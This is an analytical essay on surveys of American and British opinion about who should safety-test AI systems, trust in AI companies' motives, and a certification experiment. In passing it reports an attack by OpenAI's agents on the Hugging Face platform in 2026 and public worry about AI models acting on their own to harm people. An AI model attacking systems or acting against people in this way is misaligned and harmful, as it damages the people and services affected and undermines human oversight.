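When Americans can pick as many testers as they like, they choose independent experts about twice as often as AI companies. In 2025, the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that works on technology and national security, asked US adults who should test the safety of AI systems before their release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. The question was about who should do the testing, so the 37% figure doesn't measure how many people trust companies to test their own products.

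### What 37% for companies can mean

The three shares add up to 157%, so people could choose more than one tester. The shares for experts (72%) and companies (37%) add up to 109%, so at least 9% of respondents chose both, give or take a point for rounding. The exact overlap can't be calculated from these shares.

| Choice | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and companies | 9% | 37% |
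| Companies but not experts | 0% | 28% |
| Experts but not companies | 35% | 63% |
| Neither experts nor companies | 0% | 28% |

28% of respondents did not choose independent experts, so at most 28% wanted companies to test without them. The share content with company testing alone may be smaller, since some of these respondents may also have chosen the government.

The 63% who did not choose companies are unlikely to all think that a developer should release a system without testing it. The question was about who *should* test, and people tend to answer such questions by naming the tester they would insist on, without meaning that no one else should test. People who assume that companies test anyway, as the British focus groups did, have little reason to choose them, so the 37% figure may well understate how many people take company testing for granted.

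Carelessness could also lower the figure. *Appendix C* of a 2019 study of American opinion by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examined a question that let people tick several items. Those who ticked few items, or chose "none of the above", were more likely to show signs of inattention, such as finishing the survey unusually fast or slowly. That question was not about who should test AI systems, but the same habit would lead a hurried respondent to tick "independent experts" and skip the other options.

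The figure can also overstate how many people would accept a company's own test results, because some who chose companies may only have meant that companies have a duty to test. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found support for such a duty among 1,601 adults in California. They thought government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm. They also wanted industry to help write safety guidelines.

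Vigers and Lall also report on a second Gallup question, about who should make the rules. 54% wanted the US government to create rules for AI companies, 53% wanted companies to work together on a shared set, and only 16% thought each company should be allowed to create its own. Since 37% accepted each company as a tester, at least 21% of respondents must have been willing to let a company run tests but not write its own rules. Their position makes sense because a developer can gain a lot by choosing the threshold, as the disputes over Anthropic's thresholds showed. About half were happy for companies to write rules jointly, so many people seem to object less to the industry's involvement than to a single company deciding for itself. However, joint rules could still be lenient if every company writing them would benefit from that.

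Gallup and SCSP conducted another survey, of 3,152 adults, in June 2026. According to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), 68% called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier, while trust in the technology stayed low and largely unchanged. This stability in trust is some reason to think that the earlier answers about who should test AI still roughly hold, although trusting a technology is different from trusting whoever tests it.

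### Who should run the most capable systems

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults on the standing panel of RAND, a research organisation, in March and April 2025. Respondents first rated how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a scale up to 10, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or higher. The researchers gave the US government and non-profit organisations as examples of a responsible entity but did not mention companies, so respondents probably had an outside body in mind.

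The next question was "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents had to choose one of seven answers: private firms, the US government, a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, no oversight necessary, and none of the above.

The survey asked who should manage and operate AI rather than who should test it, which makes it weaker evidence on self-assessment. A person may think that OpenAI should run the models it built and still want somebody else to decide whether they are safe. Another may not want a private company to control very powerful AI, however good its tests are. Sargent and colleagues chose the wording because they thought people would find it easier to say who should run AI than to judge abstract schemes for governing it, which is probably true. The list of answers also mixes two subjects, since "no oversight necessary"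 is not about who should operate AI.

"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Sargent and colleagues interpret it as having no opinion or preferring not to answer. Some respondents surely meant that, but people who were sure that nobody on the list deserved their trust would also have chosen it. The British focus groups in which nobody could name a person they trusted on AI suggest that such people exist. A separate "don't know" option would have distinguished them from respondents with no opinion.

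The multinational and public-private partnerships came next, and together they attracted more than half of those who chose a substantive option. Sargent and colleagues describe support for private firms and for the US government as moderate. Private firms must have received less than 25%, because three other answers were more popular and the four shares can't add up to more than 100%. Some people who preferred a public-private partnership also wanted companies to take part, but not alone.

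Sargent and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how each characteristic of the respondents changes the odds of choosing an option over "none of the above" when the other measured characteristics stay the same. For private firms, the coefficient on the importance of monitoring was −0.097. Each extra point on the importance scale went with about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" (e^−0.097 ≈ 0.91).

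Over ten points on the monitoring scale, the odds of choosing private firms rather than "none of the above" fall to 38% of where they started. If 50 people who rated monitoring at 0 chose private firms for every 100 who chose "none of the above", the model would predict about 19 for every 100 among otherwise similar people who rated it at 10. The effect is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and few people rated monitoring near 0. Still, the people who cared most about oversight were the least inclined to leave AI with companies. The odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by about 23% with each point.

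Other differences had less to do with oversight. Men's odds of choosing private firms were about 2.6 times women's, and every older generation was more favourable to firms than Generation Z, defined as people born from 1995 to 2012. Respondents who worried more about China leading in AI were also somewhat more likely to choose private firms or the US government. Some people may therefore have chosen companies because they favour American control, and may have no particular view about how well the companies test.

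### Independent regulation and proof before sale in Britain

British surveys have concentrated on regulators. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that argues for stronger AI regulation, polled 1,928 UK adults. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% thought it important for AI to be regulated independently, and 1% thought it not at all important. 82% supported mandatory safety testing, and 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they "are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down".

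Parker, an associate director of the institute, argues from these results that AI should be "safe before sale". The results are good evidence that people want a check before release and somebody with authority over the companies. They are weaker evidence about who should carry out the check, since an independent regulator could leave the testing to the companies. The statement about proof also doesn't specify who should provide the proof or judge it, so a company could argue that a good system card meets the condition.

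Some press reports made the result sound more specific than it was. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% support an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, describes the public as wanting a regulator rather than self-regulation by companies. Both are plausible summaries of the poll as a whole, since 89% also wanted government or regulators to be able to halt AI tools found to cause harm. But a person can consider independence important without having decided whether Britain needs a new regulator or what powers it should have.

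The Ada Lovelace Institute also runs a larger survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. According to Modhvadia in *How do people feel about AI* (2025), both waves used random probability sampling, in which researchers select people by chance instead of accepting volunteers. This is the most reliable way to find out what a whole population thinks. The report also draws attention to groups that surveys often miss, including people with low digital skills or low incomes.

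The second wave covered 3,513 UK residents. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the first wave. The first wave left out Northern Ireland, but that can't explain the rise, because only about 3% of the UK's population lives there. Even if everyone there had agreed, including them would have raised the first wave's figure by only about one point.

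National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI* reports that over 75% wanted government or independent regulators, "rather than private companies alone", to oversee AI safety. Because of the word "alone", this majority includes both people who want Google DeepMind to test its models thoroughly, with a regulator checking the work, and people who want the company kept out of the process. The result fits the weaker form of the focus groups' objection, that a developer should not be the only judge.

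British opinion may also be unusually firm on this. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Social Europe, 2026) reports on a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries. Majorities in every country favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, ranging from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK. The survey also predates the events that sharpened the debate in 2026, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

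### Company testing or a formal government review

The AI Policy Institute, a US group that campaigns for regulation of advanced AI, has asked the question closest to a choice between self-assessment and an outside check. On 10 and 11 June 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two approaches (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Under "light-touch oversight", the government would "rely mostly on companies to test their own AI models" and step in mainly after problems occurred. Under the other approach, the government would formally review the most advanced models before wide release. Respondents preferred the government review by 68% to 20%, with 12% not sure.

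Two related questions produced similar results. Voters preferred standards that the federal government sets and evaluates over standards that companies write and check themselves, by 62% to 24%. They preferred a required government review to a voluntary one by 65% to 22%.

A campaigning group has a reason to write questions that favour its cause. The question on standards is reasonably fair, because it opens with the best argument for the companies, that they understand the technology best. The question on testing is less balanced. It includes a warning about red tape, but it also compares AI review to the review of new drugs, which most people know about and few would abolish. It also pairs company testing with a government that acts only after things go wrong. A voter who would accept company tests backed by frequent inspections has no option that matches that view, and would probably choose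 the formal review.

The 2026 survey also left out independent experts, the most popular choice in the Gallup survey, so anyone who wanted an outside check had to choose the government. Gallup offered both options, and only 48% chose the government. Some of the 68% who supported government review in 2026 would therefore probably have preferred independent experts. The 20-point gap can't be used to measure how many, because the surveys were carried out at different times and questioned different groups of people.

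In the same survey, 71% of voters supported a bill that would require companies building the most powerful systems to conduct safety tests before release. If the same people answered both questions, at least 39% supported the bill and also chose the formal review, because 71% and 68% add up to 139%. Many voters evidently want companies to test and government to review, as is ordinary for medicines. Someone could easily misuse either result by quoting it alone. The 71% on its own shows support for mandatory self-assessment, so a lobbyist could quote it against outside review, and a campaigner could quote the 20% as proof that nobody wants company testing.

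76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans preferred required review, compared with 50% of voters under 35. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) overstates Republican support in a chart heading stating that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans. The institute's toplines show 62% of Republicans supporting required review and 61% supporting government-led standards. The error changes little because both figures are clear majorities, but it is a reason to use the toplines rather than the institute's summary.

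The institute recruited respondents from online panels that people join by choice, then weighted the answers to match the electorate. This method is more prone to error than random sampling because people who volunteer for surveys may differ from other voters in ways that weighting doesn't correct. The institute says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got very similar results. Better sampling would not, however, correct for the missing answer option.

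### How the form of the question changes the answer

Across these American survey questions, 16% to 37% of people supported leaving matters to companies. Among questions with two options, the highest figure was 35%, in *AI Governance* by Fathom, a US non-profit that promotes outside verification of AI. In that survey, 53% preferred shared decision-making.

| Survey | Subject | Form of answer | Support for companies |
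|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Testing before release | Several answers allowed | 37% |
| Vigers and Lall | Each company writing its own rules | Several answers allowed | 16% |
| Sargent and colleagues | Managing and operating advanced AI | One of seven | Below 25% |
| AI Policy Institute | Relying mostly on company tests | One of two, or not sure | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute | Writing and checking standards | One of two, or not sure | 24% |
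| Fathom | Making decisions about AI | Choice between two approaches | 35% |

Some of the variation in survey results comes from what the questions ask about. People may reasonably trust a company to run a test but not to write the standard. The answer format also matters. When respondents can select several options, everyone who sees a role for companies can select them, including people who would rank them third. A single-choice question leaves out some of that support, because a person who wants two layers of checking must drop one. The result shows which layer people would keep, which is useful if a government can have only one. Most governments don't face that choice, because an outside review usually starts from the developer's own tests.

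Changing the alternative in a survey question can also change the result substantially, even if opinions stay the same. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of respondents wanted to ban new data centres from their community when the alternative was a local data centre with no rules specific to AI. Only 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules. Similarly, company testing will be popular in a poll that compares it with no testing, but unpopular in one that compares it with expert review.

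Surveys also differ in how they treat people who have no view. The AI Policy Institute let people answer "not sure", and between 12% and 14% did so in its questions on testing, review and standards. In RAND's survey, people with no view could only choose "none of the above" or guess. If a survey offers neither option, people who have never thought about the matter choose whichever answer sounds more sensible, which favors answers that mention "independent" or "safety". There are many such people. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) found that 31% of Americans, and 46% of political independents, had read or heard only a little, or nothing at all, about recent developments in AI.

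The Program for Public Consultation briefs respondents on the benefits of AI and the concerns about it during the survey. This makes their answers better informed, but the results show what the public might think after a briefing that most chatbot users have not had.

Trade-offs probably matter most, because almost anyone will support a safety test that seems to have no drawbacks. In Fathom's survey, 86% rated trust and verification as important, but only 53% preferred shared decisions to company control. Respondents preferred international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) to full US control by just 49% to 41%. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, its three proposals for controlling AI drew 82% to 86% support when respondents had only to agree or disagree with a statement. Its proposals for testing and review, which came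 with arguments on both sides, drew 59% to 71%. People tend to agree with a statement when they aren't shown an opposing argument, but the format can't explain the whole gap because the proposals also differed.

Several pollsters mentioned a drawback of stricter rules, such as slower development, and majorities mostly still favored safety. Vigers and Lall found that 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development went more slowly. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. *UK Compass*, which draws on a survey of 2,774 UK adults, reports that people chose safety over economic opportunity in all six trade-offs presented, one of which concerned independent oversight.

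Slower development is easy to accept, though, because it mainly affects companies, and people who already think AI is moving too fast may see it as a benefit. National rivalry is harder to set aside. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) shows that 72% of respondents rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, almost the same share as wanted strong monitoring. RAND asked about the two separately, so respondents didn't have to say how much of one they would give up for the other. A harder test would ask people to choose between a useful medical tool now, checked only by its maker, and the same tool in a year, at a higher price and with an independent report.

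## Surveys on trust in AI companies and beliefs about their motives

Few Americans think AI companies mainly have the public in mind when they propose rules for their own industry. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports the company's June poll of 1,690 US adults. Of the respondents, 43% said the proposals mainly benefit the companies, 9% said they mainly protect the public, and 15% thought the companies had both aims equally. The other 33% were unsure or felt they knew too little.

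Questions about who should test AI record people's preferences but not their reasons. This question is about the reason the British focus groups gave, which is a doubt about benevolence in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model. It concerns proposed rules, so a respondent could suspect a company's lobbying and still believe its test results. But people who suspect the lobbying probably also doubt the results, because a company that would shape a law in its own favour has much the same reason to skew a test.

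The wording kept the 9% low, because respondents who chose the public-spirited answer had to agree that the companies are "genuinely trying to prevent harm". Anyone who thinks an AI executive sincerely fears the technology but would also like to burden smaller rivals belongs among the 15%. So about 24% thought the companies were motivated at least as much by public spirit as by self-interest. Still, nearly two-thirds of the people who had a view thought self-interest was the main motive.

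### Anthropic or the government as the judge of a model

Verasight polled people while Anthropic and the US government were publicly disagreeing about whether a new AI model was safe, a dispute on which the Trump administration had been outspoken. Asked which of the two they would trust more to judge the model's safety if forced to choose, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

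Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) states in a heading that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge a model's safety. The ratio is right, but it describes only the 44% of respondents who chose one or the other. If the undecided had been pressed to choose and nearly two-thirds had picked Anthropic, the company would have come out ahead. I doubt they would have, given what the same respondents said about motives, but the poll can't confirm that.

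The undecided share was large mostly because people didn't know the case. Few had any experience of the company. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found in February that 6% of US adults used Anthropic's chatbot Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. The undecided 56% were not necessarily neutral between the two judges or satisfied with both. They did have opinions about AI safety, since they answered the poll's other questions.

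Party loyalty probably affected the answers too. Among Republicans, whose party held the White House, 38% trusted the government more and 9% trusted Anthropic more. Democrats also leaned towards the government, according to Verasight, despite the administration's part in the dispute.

Another question in the poll shows that including a name can affect people's answers. Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told a random part of the sample that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, and among Republicans it fell from 59% to 48%. The safety question always named Anthropic, so it isn't clear how much the answers reflected views of Anthropic and how much they reflected views of companies judging their own models.

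### Disclosure, outside review and the final say

Respondents were much more certain about rules. Eighty-nine percent supported making companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review of those systems before deployment. Among Democrats, 90% supported disclosure and 91% supported review, compared with 88% and 87% of Republicans.

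These two questions had no "not sure" answer, which probably raised the totals. Even so, 89% of respondents supported independent review and 56% had no opinion on whom to trust in the Anthropic dispute, so at least 45% must have been in both groups. People can evidently want an outsider to review a case without following it themselves.

About 80% of respondents would let the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk", but only 49% thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety. Another 16% would leave the decision to the company, and 35% weren't sure. At least 31% of respondents therefore supported the power to block but did not give the government the final say. Some of them may have chosen "not sure", which was an option only in the second question. The first question was also about a system already judged to be a risk,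 whereas the second was about cases where the government and the company disagree on that judgement.

The 49% also exceeds the 30% who trusted the government more than Anthropic on the new model. So at least 19% would give the government the last word in general without saying it was the better judge in this case. These views are compatible, since people can accept the government's right to decide without believing it is always right.

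A Fox News poll of voters in December 2025 found a different order. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first only because the question split government into three options, which together drew 61%. The 28% is well above the 16% in the Verasight poll, perhaps because the Fox question's phrase "the tech industry itself" suggests companies watching one another, and because the question did not mention a dispute.

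The two Verasight pages differ slightly. One gives 16% for the companies' final say and 80% for the power to block, while the other gives 15% and 81%, apparently because of rounding. They also give different interview dates, 18–19 June and 18–29 June, but both are before the incidents of July.

### Whether developers put safety before profit

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. The survey included a more direct question about motives, asking whether people trusted the makers of large language models, such as OpenAI, to "put safety over profits". People could answer "no", "not sure" or "yes", which the researchers scored as 1, 4 and 7. The paper reports an average of 3.19 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.40.

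An average of 3.19 out of 7 is hard for most readers to interpret, but because only three scores were possible, the two published figures are enough to calculate the share of respondents who gave each answer. Here, *y* is the share who said yes and *n* is the share who said no.

- The average is 4 + 3(*y* − *n*) = 3.19, so *y* − *n* = −0.27.
- The squared standard deviation is 9(*y* + *n*) − 0.81² = 2.40², so *y* + *n* ≈ 0.71.

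About 49% said no, 22% said yes and 29% weren't sure. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, distrust of the developers' priorities was already more than twice as common as trust. People who said no might believe that companies put profit first, or they might just be unwilling to assume that companies have good intentions.

The survey also asked whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions, which is closer to a question about ability. The published average of 4.84, which would mean that most people thought they could, appears to be a mistake. The published figures repeat those for a question about government power, and the average doesn't fit the 3.34 that Bullock and colleagues report for their three company questions combined. An average of about 3.41 would fit. If that is right, "no" led "yes" by about 20 points on control, compared with 27 points on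 safety and profit. People doubted both the companies' ability and their motives, although the control question set a high standard by including every future version.

Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI development. Among people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in government and in AI itself, each standard deviation of extra trust in companies went with 0.27 standard deviations less support. When the researchers also accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was, that figure fell to 0.14, and the link between trust in companies and support for banning the most advanced AI disappeared. Some people who trust the companies may therefore oppose regulation largely because they see less danger, though a single survey can't show which belief came first.

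Some surveys measure what people want from companies rather than what they believe about them. In March 2026 Just Capital, which ranks companies on the American public's priorities, had 2,012 adults weigh AI issues against one another. Its report *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* (2026) lists the top three priorities as keeping humans in charge, protecting personal data, and preventing harm, deception and manipulation. Only 16 of the 110 companies whose disclosures Just Capital reviewed mentioned preventing those harms. Just Capital concludes that people will trust companies that show they manage the risks, which may be right, but a ranking of priorities doesn't test it.

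### Anthropic's survey of the public

The frontier developer Anthropic (2026) commissioned the largest of these surveys, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States between 1 November and 11 December 2025. 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution the survey listed, below state and local government (19%), the federal government (20%), international bodies (20%) and independent experts (43%).

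A company that pays for a survey can choose the questions and decide which answers to publish. The headline result here is bad for the sponsor's industry, which makes it more believable. But Anthropic presents the findings alongside its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent testing and a government power to block or recall dangerous systems, and public support for such measures helps its case. A reader who shares the suspicions in the Verasight poll might see the survey as part of the same lobbying.

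The sample is so large that chance error is only about 0.6 points nationally. But YouGov drew it from an online panel, and a large sample doesn't correct the weaknesses of such panels. The question also covers far more than safety tests. Decisions about how AI is "developed and used" include what to build and whose jobs it might replace, so the 15% doesn't measure how many people would believe a system card.

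Anthropic also asked how to ensure that AI serves humanity, and let people choose three answers. 47% chose legal liability for harm, 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Liability applies after harm has occurred, and doesn't require anyone to trust the company's tests beforehand. Its popularity suggests that many people are thinking about penalties for companies' bad judgement as well as checks on it.

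### Trust from 2018 to 2026

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. In the survey, 41% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in tech companies to manage AI in the public's best interests, compared with 26% for the federal government. For developing AI, 44% had that much confidence in tech companies, and about half had it in university researchers and in the US military.

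The interviews took place soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, and Facebook got the lowest rating of all the organisations. More than four in ten people had no confidence in it. But people also rated every other named tech giant lower than "tech companies" in general. This is another reason for caution about the Anthropic question, since a named company may be rated lower than an unnamed one even when people know nothing specific against it.

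Comparing the 41% with a recent figure cannot show that trust has collapsed, because the questions are too different, as the table makes clear.

| Survey | Date | What people judged | Positive answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | June 2018 | Tech companies managing AI in the public's interest | A great deal or a fair amount | 41% |
| Pew Research Center | August 2024 | US companies developing and using AI responsibly | A great deal, quite a bit or some | 32% |
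| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | The same | The same | 33% |
| Anthropic | November–December 2025 | AI companies making decisions about AI | Trust | 15% |

The only question in the table that was repeated exactly shows almost no change in Americans' confidence in companies. In both August 2024 and February 2026, 59% had not too much confidence or none, even though the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 40% to 48%. Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, so the measured level of trust depends heavily on whether "some" confidence counts as trust.

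The yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup covers businesses in general, most of which use AI built by others. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The drop ended two years of gradual improvement, though trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Over the same year, the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, close to the 40% recorded in 2023.

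Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on interviews from 24 to 27 September 2026, reports that 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot. It also reports that 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. The results came out on 30 September, a day after companies signed the voluntary White House accord, but the interviews ended two days before the signing, so they do not measure reactions to it.

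### What the summer's incidents did to opinion

None of these surveys can isolate the effect of the summer's incidents. That would require asking the same question shortly before and shortly after the news broke, with little else happening in between. Pew's latest interviews on confidence in companies came five months before the July incidents. Gallup's article dates the Bentley survey only by year, so readers can't tell which events respondents knew about. The Verasight poll came just before the incidents, but no autumn poll repeated its questions about motives.

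The Quinnipiac University Poll comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because it asked about AI in both March and September. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its March release, had already reported that views were souring and trust was low, so the incidents can't have created the pessimism. They could still have damaged trust in the companies, because an attack on a platform for AI developers may alarm people who expect no harm from it in their daily lives.

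By September, company leaders had called for a slowdown and the president had opposed one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. That worry might have come from the incidents, the executives' warnings, or films.

The October polls came after the accord, but they measured opinions of AI and politicians more than opinions of the companies. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably between 1 and 5 October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. This shift favours the industry and doesn't fit a steady decline in trust. However, two polls can differ by a few points by chance, and there is little basis for crediting the accord with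 the change.

Other polls from the same weeks found more pessimism. In a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 30 September to 5 October, in the accord's first week, 57% of registered voters thought the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress, according to VietTimes' *60% cử tri Mỹ cho rằng chính quyền Trump xem nhẹ* (2026).

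### Governments as the alternative

People who distrust companies may not trust the government either. In Pew's February survey, 25% of Americans had at least some confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, 8 points fewer than had the same confidence in companies to act responsibly. The share with no confidence in the government rose from 21% in 2024 to 26%. Yet the government scored slightly higher than AI companies in Anthropic's survey, and much higher than Anthropic itself in the Verasight poll.

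Differences between the questions can explain much of this. Pew Research Center asked whether the government would be *effective*, which is about ability, and whether companies would be *responsible*, which is about integrity. A person can think the government is ineffective and still want it to decide, because it doesn't profit from the release and voters can remove it.

The United States is also an unusual case, because it had the lowest share of people who trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly among 30 countries that Ipsos surveyed in March and April 2025. The average across those countries was 54%, according to *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

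| Country | Trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| Malaysia | 73% |
| Thailand | 70% |
| Germany | 49% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| Japan | 32% |
| United States | 31% |

A description of the chart on Stanford HAI's website gives 91% for Singapore, but the chart and the chapter's text give 81%.

In the same survey, 48% of people across the countries trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, 6 points below the average for trust in governments to regulate AI. The comparison is rough because protecting data is a different task from regulating a technology, and the question covers any company that uses AI. But it suggests that the choice between trusting companies and trusting the government differs between Singapore, where four in five people trust the government to regulate AI, and Britain and the United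 States, where most do not.

Even within one country, the level of trust depends heavily on the question. Stanford HAI also cites a Pew survey from spring 2025 in which 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. In another survey from the same few months, only 31% of Americans trusted the government on AI.

Independent experts avoid some of this difficulty. Their 43% share in Anthropic's survey is more than double that of any level of government, and university researchers were also at the top in 2018. It is unclear from either result who would appoint or pay the experts.

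### Age, party and use of AI

Young adults have become the most distrustful group in the Bentley and Gallup series. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share who trusted businesses with AI fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In 2018, by contrast, Zhang and Dafoe found that older Americans supported developing AI less than younger ones did.

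In the Verasight poll, however, adults under 30 were less likely than those aged 65 and over to strongly support making companies publish their test results (47% compared with 63%). The poll didn't cover people's reasons, but some young people may doubt that a company's published results would tell them much, or older people may just hold firmer views about regulation.

Party differences depend on whom respondents are asked about. Republicans trusted businesses with AI more than other political groups did, at 35%, though that was down from 41% in 2025, the largest fall of any group. They were also the most inclined to back the government against Anthropic. Someone who generally trusts business may still side with their own party's president against a particular company. Anthropic found that majorities of Democrats (79%), independents (69%) and Republicans (68%) favoured some government involvement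 in AI.

People who use AI a lot trust AI companies more, but they want about as much oversight as everyone else. Anthropic found that the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were more trusting of every institution on the list, including AI companies. Yet 74% of them wanted government involvement, compared with 71% of the public. In the 2023 survey, people who came across AI more often also trusted AI companies more, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlation with trust in government was almost the same, at 0.42.

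That similarity makes it doubtful that using a chatbot makes people trust its maker, since chatbot use is unlikely to make them trust the government as well. Frequent users may be more trusting to begin with. They are also more likely to be young, male, urban and educated, and nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's heavy users described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. If frequent users were already more trusting, trust in AI companies won't necessarily rise as people who are more cautious start using AI because their employers expect it.

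## Experiments on certificates, certifiers and interested sources

British adults approve less of a company certifying its own AI than of government certification, but they seem to rate the company about the same as a commercial auditor. Blösser and Weihrauch (2023), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, found this in an online experiment with 404 people. Each participant judged only one certifier, which is closer to how a buyer comes across a certificate than the side-by-side comparisons usually made in surveys and focus groups.

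### Who issues the certificate

Participants watched a 90-second clip about AI and read that a certifier would test AI decisions against international standards from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The certifier was the government, a non-governmental organisation (NGO), a commercial third party, or the company itself, declaring that it met the standard. Participants then rated how much they approved of that certifier for eight uses of AI, such as allocating social housing, reading medical scans and pricing insurance.

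| Certifier | Participants | Average approval (1 to 7) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 100 | 4.79 | 1.25 |
| NGO | 102 | 4.47 | 1.42 |
| Commercial third party | 100 | 4.19 | 1.72 |
| The company itself | 102 | 4.17 | 1.76 |

Only the government's leads over the commercial third party and the company were statistically significant. Its lead over the company was 0.62 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen person judging the government would be more approving than a randomly chosen person judging the company roughly six times in ten. The paper gives an overall effect size (ω²) of 0.058, which would mean the choice of certifier accounted for nearly 6% of the variation in approval, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 2%.

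The company and the commercial third party were only 0.02 points apart, but with about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of up to half a point in either direction. The NGO's 0.30-point lead over the company may also be real, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

The company's average was just above the midpoint of 4, so people on the whole neither welcomed nor rejected its certificate. Judging by the standard deviations, they also disagreed more about the company than about the government. Some may firmly object to self-certification while others see nothing wrong with it, which could also produce an average near the midpoint.

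This is milder than the reaction of the British focus groups, who liked a "certified company" least. One reason may be that the experiment removed much of what people distrust, since participants knew that the standard came from the OECD, whereas a frontier developer often writes its own thresholds and decides whether its model has reached them. Blösser and Weihrauch also suspect that some participants didn't understand the difference between a self-declaration and an outside audit, or imagined that a company making such a declaration had something like an ethics board.

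People's preferences among certifiers may also depend on whether they can compare them. In a pilot with 302 people, everyone rated every certifier, and the preference for the government and NGOs over profit-making bodies was clearer than in the main experiment. Seeing an NGO and a company side by side gives people an obvious reason to rate the company lower. But the pilot also named example organisations, such as the auditing firm KPMG, and used a less balanced sample, so the difference can't be attributed to the format alone. In the main experiment, Blösser and Weihrauch found the same preference only after merging the four groups into two, with averages of 4.63 for the non-profit bodies and 4.18 for the others.

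The government's lead over the company was widest for predictive policing, in which AI decides how many officers an area gets (5.18 compared with 4.11). Blösser and Weihrauch had suggested people might prefer an independent body for such uses, since a government certifying police software is checking its own tools. Participants evidently didn't mind this, much like the focus groups that wanted the NHS to check healthcare AI. For housing, pensions, insurance and mortgages, the four certifiers did not differ significantly.

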